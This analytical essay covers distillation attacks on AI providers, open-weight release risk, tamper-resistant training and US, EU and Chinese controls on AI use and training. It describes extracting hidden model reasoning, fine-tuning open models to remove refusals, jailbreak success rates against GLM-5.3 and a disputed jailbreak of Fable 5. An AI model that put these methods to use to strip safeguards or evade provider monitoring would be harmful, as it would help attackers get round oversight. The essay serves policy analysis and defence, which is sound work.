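Both companies now link suspicious accounts and ban them in large numbers. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report, says OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week. The companies have also made protected reasoning harder to extract. This reasoning is valuable training data because it contains information that the final answer leaves out.

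Anthropic and OpenAI both report large improvements in their own measurements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

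A little independent evidence supports this. Outside researchers found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies acknowledged their report. But KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French news report, notes that nobody has independently audited Anthropic's figures, and that a drop in attacks on Claude doesn't show that the attackers gave up, since they may have turned to another provider.

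These results are also about hidden reasoning, and users still receive the final answers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that distillers also buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Banning fraudulent accounts doesn't stop that trade.

The countermeasures also burden legitimate customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives Anthropic's false positive rate as less than 0.1%. At 0.1%, about 10 of the security firm's 10,000 requests in a night would be blocked, and perhaps more, because a long run of similar requests can look like distillation. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive for attackers but also bills legitimate customers for requests blocked by mistake.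 Some developers had to adapt their software to the new handling of reasoning. Anthropic says it also gave up revenue from trillions of tokens.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more drastic measure in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They want providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. If the provider mistakenly suspected the security firm, the firm might unknowingly pass a faulty repair on to a client. A visible refusal is safer, because the firm can complain or use another tool.

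Anthropic has announced safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that make the model less effective for people building competing models, and it does not tell those users when they are affected (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected these hidden safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its safeguards against distillation are visible to the user. A researcher affected by the hidden safeguards couldn't tell whether a poor answer reflected the model's real limits, which would make any study of the model unreliable.

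### How much the student learns

The three agencies call distillation the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. Anthropic claims that rapid advances by Chinese labs depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues more modestly that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower". Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, and the Chinese government has rejected the accusations in general.

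The public evidence shows that large campaigns took place, but not how much they achieved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the agencies' advisory and Anthropic's figures. The advisory's dates also conflict. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August of that year, so GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions.

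The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation helped these companies either. If answers averaged 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), DeepSeek would have collected 300 million tokens from Claude and MiniMax 26 billion. These amounts are small compared with the trillions of tokens developers use to train leading models. But ten examples were enough to change how GPT-3.5 behaved, and carefully chosen data near the end of training can have a large effect. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the central question in the dispute.

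The answer also depends on the student. According to a Frontier Model Forum briefing, the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on how much computing power is available to train it. The novice could save every answer Finder gave him and still be unable to train a useful model. The criminal group has servers and engineers, so it could gain much more from the same answers.

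OpenAI's internal study tested more directly what protected reasoning adds. The researchers trained two versions of the same pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other on what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computing tested, and the other version was ahead at lower amounts.

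OpenAI concludes that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The results only partly support this, because the advantage of training on the reasoning disappeared in some conditions. The study also compares two student models that both learned from the teacher, so the difference between them doesn't show how much a student gains from visible answers alone.

A provider can act before it knows how much distillation transfers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) recommended measures such as sharing information about attackers and helping companies monitor misuse. Because these also help against other threats, they would be worth having even if distillation turned out to transfer little. To decide on more burdensome restrictions, Finder's provider could train one student model on Finder's ordinary answers and another without them, and then ask both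 to write exploits.

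## Releasing or withholding the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer check who uses the model, limit what they train it to do, or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out the advantages for users, who can run the model privately, adapt it to their own work, pay only for the computing, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire.

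Finder's weights would give the criminal group the same independence. The group could remove the refusals and post the altered copy for anyone to download, including the novice. A developer therefore has to judge a release by what the most skilled person likely to modify and share the model could make it do.

Resistance to jailbreaks is a poor guide to whether a model's weights are safe to release. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It seemed somewhat harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI noted that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

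### Testing the worst version someone could make

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), before releasing gpt-oss-120b the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High level in biology and chemistry, or in cyber. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out by making the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss they could. They assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train a model this good from scratch. The criminal group might fit that description if it were very well funded.

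The OpenAI researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They compared both with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. They also compared the biology version with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

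The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The cyber version barely improved and stayed below o3 on every test. Removing refusals didn't help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of a professional hacking set. An attacker could make that many attempts on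 his own copy of a program, but a company would probably notice them on its live systems.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model didn't reach High in either area, and OpenAI released it. The study also provided slight evidence that weak data filtering may have little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, a much milder step than trying to remove all material on the subject. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction.

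Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, so their comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to other open-weight models. But they may have underestimated the danger in other ways, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't add back the documents on weapons that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker could try to add them, and better tools will keep appearing after the release. Since the developer can't take the weights back, its worst-case result should be comfortably below the threshold at release.

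### Small additions to what people can download

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, meaning how much risk a release adds beyond that of the models people can already download. This is sensible, because withholding a model does little good if an equal one is freely available. But small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some test, and the best open-weight model scores 40. If each new release adds 3 points, every developer can say that its own model changes little, and the seventh release scores 61. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is regardless of the alternatives.

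Open-weight models improved quickly in cybersecurity in 2026. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the most capable. CAISI then found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by mid-September CAISI had ranked Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, first.

A developer that released another model as capable as GLM-5.3 could truthfully call its marginal risk small, but the absolute risk would be much larger than it was for gpt-oss. On AISI's tests of specific cyber skills, even GLM-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber. Someone who had the weights could run the model without most of the safeguards OpenAI uses at that level.

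### Making harmful retraining costly

Tamper resistance is an attempt to build a safeguard into the weights that survives retraining. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training a model so that an attacker who wants it for a harmful task gains nothing by starting from it. They measured the attacker's gain like this:

gain = best score from retraining the published model − best score from retraining a blank model

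The blank model starts with random weights, and the attacker has the same small set of examples to train either model. If the gain is zero or less, he would do at least as well by starting from scratch.

To get there, the developer plays the attacker during training. The software makes a temporary copy of the model, retrains it on the harmful task for several steps, and records how well it does after each one. It then adjusts the original weights to lower this total:

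total loss = (loss on the wanted task) − (average loss on the harmful task during the simulated retraining)

The total falls when the model gets better at the wanted task or when the simulated attacker does worse. Over many rounds, the weights should settle at values from which retraining for the harmful task makes little progress.

Henderson and colleagues tried this on a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies with neutral pronouns. They wanted the model to be useful for identifying a person's profession but not the person's gender. Identifying gender stood in for a government's attempt to pick out members of a minority. After the training, an attacker who tried 50 combinations of settings did no better with this model than with a blank one, and the model could still identify professions. Simulating 16 steps of an attack was enough, even though the attacker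 could use up to 1,000. A simpler method, which removed the information without simulating an attack, didn't hinder the attacker at all.

The experiment covered only attackers with little data, and the developer had to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it. Finder would be a harder case, because training that blocked attacks would probably also weaken its ability to do legitimate exploit work.

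Later defences have also been weak, lasting at most several hundred steps in the outside tests that Casper and colleagues describe. Developers don't seem to have relied on them. The Future of Life Institute recorded in late 2025 that seven of the eight companies it compared had released the weights of at least one model, none of them with tamper-resistant safeguards.

A much stronger defence could still be too weak for an open release, because only one person has to defeat it and share the result. Suppose it raised the cost of retraining from $50 to $50,000. That would stop novices and most hobbyists. But if one group paid and 10,000 people downloaded the retrained model, the cost would come to $5 per person, and the group might not charge for it. Tamper resistance is more useful when few people have the weights and don't want to share them, for example after a theft.

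### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks. The attack on one network required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | On short tasks, similar to | On simulated networks |
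|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concludes that the best open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few networks. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

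The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many more attempts may make up for some of the difference in skill.

AISI cautioned that its estimate didn't show whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber capability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 partly settled this question within weeks.

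### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai first gave the model only to selected security partners. The journalists Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons before.

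Z.ai held back the weights only briefly, publishing them after two weeks of safety evaluation with its partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an online news report. It had also warned organizations about flaws in their systems. Two weeks is enough time to fix some urgent flaws, but many organizations take longer to install an update. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

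Anthropic then tested the model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough that it could easily be chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and the weights of GLM-5.3 came out in August, so on this test GLM-5.3 was about four months behind.

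A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in the Chrome browser, into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40. If attackers can do the same, organizations have less time to install a patch after a software maker announces a flaw.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They also made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less and could still do most ordinary tasks. Anthropic concludes that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but acknowledges that defenders can benefit too. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.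 But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests, which outsiders can't do as easily with Mythos Preview.

### Whether the lag helps defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Anthropic made this argument for restricting access to Mythos Preview, and says the organizations it selected found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

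Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it, so the value of the lag depends on how fast repairs happen. Suppose, with an invented rate, that software makers repair a tenth of the remaining known flaws each month. After m months, they have repaired this share:

share repaired = 1 − 0.9ᵐ

With a lag of 6 to 10 months, defenders would repair between 47% and 65% of the flaws in time, compared with between 34% and 52% for a lag of 4 to 7 months. The shorter lag still helps, but a provider that wants to make good use of it should give defenders early access and help them repair flaws as well as find them.

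Critics of restricted access, including critics of Daybreak Blue, object that attackers use open-weight models instead, while the restrictions hold back defenders. Henderson and colleagues argued more generally in 2023 that controlling access to a model works only if everyone who can train an equally capable one also controls access. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's open-weight model against organizations in 14 countries.

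Both arguments can be right about the same capability at different times. Before any open-weight model can write a certain kind of exploit, a provider that restricts this capability keeps it from most attackers. Once an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 can write that kind of exploit, the restriction mainly affects people who obey the rules, and the provider should consider giving defenders access with lighter vetting. The provider would still have reason to restrict capabilities that only its newest models have.

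Even then, the provider shouldn't open an old capability to everyone as soon as an open-weight model catches up. GLM-5.3's 320 billion weights take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory, so the novice would have to rent servers or find someone who runs an unrestricted copy. Criminals have also kept using Claude despite its safeguards, which suggests that convenience matters to them.

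Defenders can also switch to open-weight models, but an organization that runs such a model itself has to manage its own access controls, logs, monitoring and testing, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* explains. The security firm could probably handle that work, but a small hospital couldn't.

### Chinese developers reduce what they release

In October and November 2026, three large Chinese developers announced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities.

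| Model | What the developer says it did | What it said about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removed cyber-related data from training and kept general coding | Would publish them by November 4 |
| Tencent's Hy4 | Limited cyber training to defensive work | Would publish them later |
| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | Filtered out data on offensive cyber work | Not published; smaller Qwen4 models to follow |

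According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without the reductions in hacking ability scored 90.5%. The reductions doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures it published.

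The result supports the suspicion that a strong coding model can work out much of exploit writing without being trained on it. But it may understate the effect of the filtering. When one model scores over 90%, most of the tasks are probably easy for it, and a harder test might show a larger difference.

Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the rule allows nearly any open release, since the best closed models are ahead of open ones. A stricter rule would compare each model with other open-weight models and also set an absolute limit on cyber capability.

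Tencent removed more specific material from the training data for its model Hy4. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (authorized attacks on a client's systems). Hy4 can still learn to find and repair flaws. It would suit a company that checks its own code, but would be less useful to the security firm, which does penetration testing for a living.

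Sunil and Baptista add in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. The company promised to release a report on its safety tests along with the weights. The report's most important detail will be whether the testers retrained the model first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because testing the model as published can't show what the criminal group could turn it into by retraining it.

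Alibaba's decision to keep its flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed is weaker evidence of a change. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* describes the filtered training data and the plan to publish only smaller models. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* connects the model's new security measures with concern about open-weight models. But The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reported that Alibaba had already kept an earlier flagship closed in September 2025. A company may also withhold its best model simply to sell access to it.

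Ding and Anderson link the reductions to pressure from the Chinese government, which proposed an export ban on some AI hacking tools in October. The proposal can't be the whole explanation, because Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week later, and filtering the data and training such a large model takes longer than that. Moonshot must have decided to filter the data earlier, perhaps because it expected the rules or shared the concern behind them.

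For now, these reductions barely limit attackers, who can still download GLM-5.3. They will matter more if the next open-weight models would otherwise be much better at hacking, and if the developer with the strongest model is among those making the reductions. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate the risk.

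### Stolen weights

Withholding a model's weights restricts access only as long as nobody steals or leaks them. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its Llama model to approved applicants who accepted its terms, and a copy soon appeared online. Henderson and colleagues concluded that developers should plan for the possibility that anyone can eventually get the weights.

A developer's published security standard can help outsiders judge this risk if it specifies which attackers it is meant to stop. For example, a government relying on Anthropic to keep a model from another state's spies would need to know which insiders the company excluded in May 2025 from the attackers its standard covers.

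Theft can be worse than a planned release, because the thief takes the full model rather than a reduced version that the developer has tested for release. If the provider kept Finder's exploit-writing ability in a separate module, it could store the module on different machines that fewer people could access. Someone who stole the main file would then get a version of Finder that is worse at writing exploits, provided that training had confined the skill to the module.

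## Government control over who may use and who may train

A developer can keep its access tiers only while its government accepts them. In June 2026 the US government restricted use by ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its two strongest models, and Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. Governments also try to control training, mostly through the chips and computing power it needs, but those measures hardly affect someone who only sends requests to a finished model.

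### A voluntary review before release

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, sets up a way for developers to show the government their models before release. Section 3 gave agencies including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. A model whose cyber abilities are above a certain level counts as a "covered frontier model". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

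The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". Roll Call (2026) reported that developers and agencies can choose these partners together, so that organizations running critical infrastructure get early access. According to a lobbying firm's analysis, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed 90 days for the review, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

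Developers don't have to take part, and the order says it can't be used to create compulsory licensing or approval before release, according to Tech Policy Press. But the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the order doesn't define "trusted partners", and that developers will need to talk to the government to learn whether a model is covered, because the test is classified.

### The directive of June 12

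Ten days later, on June 12, the government also used export controls, directing Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The directive applied both inside and outside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Gold's *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (2026) cites a person familiar with early discussions of the executive order, who said that officials had considered barring foreign nationals from working on such models but that the idea never reached a draft.

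Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Cutting off only foreigners would have been hard, because a provider often can't see who is using a customer's product. The National Law Review warns that companies might have to control every internal tool and automated agent that passes requests to a restricted model. If Finder were under such an order, the security firm would have to check the nationality of its staff, its contractors, and any client who used a product built on Finder.

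The government gave a national security reason. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* adds that Amazon and other companies had warned that someone could jailbreak the models for malicious purposes. The two concerns are related because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model. A foreign service that signed up for Fable under a false name and got past its safeguards might obtain some of what Anthropic reserved for Mythos customers.

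### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic objected that the evidence was too weak to justify the shutdown. It said the government had described one narrow jailbreak, and only verbally. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

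Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but some outside experts agreed. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former Facebook security chief. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

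If that account of the jailbreak is complete, the objection is strong, because the shutdown kept little from attackers. But the account covers only one technique. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, which could expose abilities that other public models lack. The company aims to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. As Anthropic points out, a government that required unbreakable safeguards would have to block every leading model. If it accepts imperfect ones, it has to decide how much damage a jailbreak must allow before it withdraws a model, and the June directive didn't give Anthropic such a standard.

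Anthropic didn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The government's motives were open to question because it was already in court with Anthropic over military use of Claude. But the government soon asked OpenAI to restrict a model too, which suggests that its concern wasn't limited to Anthropic.

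### The lists of approved customers

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that access would go to more than 100 organizations, which Anthropic described as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The State of AI, an online news site, reported that Lutnick could change the list at any time.

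Lutnick's letter didn't mention Fable 5, so for a few days some customers could use the less restricted version while the version meant for the public, which had stronger safeguards, stayed off. This makes sense if the government trusted the selected organizations more than it trusted Anthropic's filters. But the arrangement didn't help foreign defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the shutdown had also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

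The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would release GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of customers the government had approved. There were about 20, and OpenAI didn't name them. It called the arrangement a temporary step towards a wider release within weeks, and said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The agencies hadn't finished the voluntary framework yet. OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, but that was probably hard to do two weeks after the government's directive to Anthropic.

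The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

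The list of June 26 therefore no longer determines who may use Mythos 5. In October, the Associated Press still described the restrictions as lifted, in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, carried by Boston 25 News. OpenAI has also expanded access to GPT-5.6 Sol beyond its first 20 customers and now offers it with standard safeguards. Companies still grant selective access through their own tiers, sometimes with the government involved. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Anthropic was working with the US government to let selected organizations test the cyber abilities of its most advanced systems. The executive order's arrangement for trusted partners is separate and voluntary.

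A government list has one advantage over a company's vetting, because intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign service. But it can also exclude capable defenders without a stated reason. OpenAI at least tells applicants to Daybreak what evidence it considers, while the organizations missing from the June lists had no public criteria to meet. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes the whole approach as volatile. A hospital that depended on one of these models would have lost access without warning, so it would be wise to have a second model ready.

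### Compute thresholds

Training a leading model takes far more computing than using one, so a government can look for large training runs instead of checking every user. The usual measure is the total number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁶ FLOP (6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³). The developer can calculate this before training starts, which is the main advantage of a compute threshold over a test of what the finished model can do.

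Several governments have used 10²⁶ operations of training compute as a regulatory threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis of China's proposed export controls, traces the figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above that size. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion rule, which required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models above the same threshold. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models above 10²⁶ to report serious safety incidents. The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵. It presumes that models above this threshold pose "systemic risk" and requires their providers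 to assess and reduce that risk.

None of these rules limits who may train a model. They require developers to report, document or test their work, or to get a licence before sending the model abroad. A developer that breaks them may be fined, but it will already have trained the model.

### Chips and rented computing

Chip export controls come closer to deciding who can train, because they can keep the equipment out of a developer's hands. The US rules identify a chip partly by a performance score:

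score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The 2023 rules required a licence to send a chip that scored 4,800 or more to China. Nvidia then offered China the H20, which can do about 148 trillion such operations per second and scores about 2,400. Any fixed limit on performance gives chip makers a reason to design just below it. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, and a few months later it began granting licences.

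The rules also depend on where the chip is going and who will use it. They remain in force, but their terms keep changing. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licences for some stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. The Associated Press wrote in October that China still couldn't get the most advanced AI chips or the machines for making them.

A company that can't import chips may be able to rent them in another country. Identity checks by cloud providers would address this. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal hadn't become a final rule by the start of 2026. Since May 2025, the department has also warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know that a customer based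 in a country such as China will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The proposed checks would make it harder for a foreign developer to rent thousands of chips unnoticed, but the developer could still use a front company, divide the work among several providers or rent from a provider outside the United States. Dividing a training run is harder than spreading requests over thousands of accounts, as the distillers did, because the chips used for training have to exchange data constantly. Identity checks are therefore probably better at catching large runs than small ones.

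### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. Someone else who modifies the model may also become a provider, with responsibility for the changes. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest, as a rule of thumb, that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

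Suppose the security firm tunes an open-weight model with 100 billion weights that its developer trained on 5 trillion tokens. The firm trains on 1,000 reports of 1,000 tokens each, for a total of 1 million tokens.

- Original training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- One third of that: 10²⁴ FLOP
- The firm's tuning: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The first factor in each multiplication is 6 times the number of weights. The firm's tuning uses less than a millionth of the compute that would make it a provider. To reach that threshold, it would have to train on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

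If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of a fixed figure. That figure is 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, which makes the limit about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the firm trained the same model on 100 billion tokens, it would use 6 × 10²² FLOP. This is above the substitute limit but below a third of the original model's compute, so the firm would be a provider only if it couldn't determine or estimate that compute.

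A modifier that passes the test has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models. The test sensibly spares small businesses paperwork about a model somebody else built, but it doesn't measure danger. The criminal group could remove every refusal from the same model with about as much computing as the firm used to teach it a reporting style. That would be too little to give the group a provider's duties, which it would be unlikely to fulfil anyway.

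These are the main levers on use and training, including China's proposal:

| Lever | How it identifies its target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The user's nationality | Lifted June 30, 2026 |
| US review before release | A classified test of cyber ability | Voluntary, under the order of June 2026 |
| US reporting of large training runs | 10²⁶ FLOP | Withdrawn January 2025 |
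| US AI Diffusion rule on closed weights | 10²⁶ FLOP and the destination | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| US chip controls | The chip's performance, destination and user | In force |
| US cloud identity checks | Foreign customers and large training runs | Proposed January 2024; not final at the start of 2026 |
| EU duties for systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | In force since August 2025 |
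| EU duties for modifiers | One third of the original computing | Guidelines since July 2025 |
| China's draft export controls | Use, computing, size or ranking | Proposed October 2026; registration in force |

### Why cheap fine-tuning escapes

An H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in practice, so 30,000 of them would take more than three months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. A run that size needs a data centre, a large supply of electricity and a supplier willing to sell the chips, and a government can watch for all of these. The firm's tuning would take about 25 minutes of calculation on one such chip, although it would need several to hold the model in memory, and it would look like any other small job at a cloud company.

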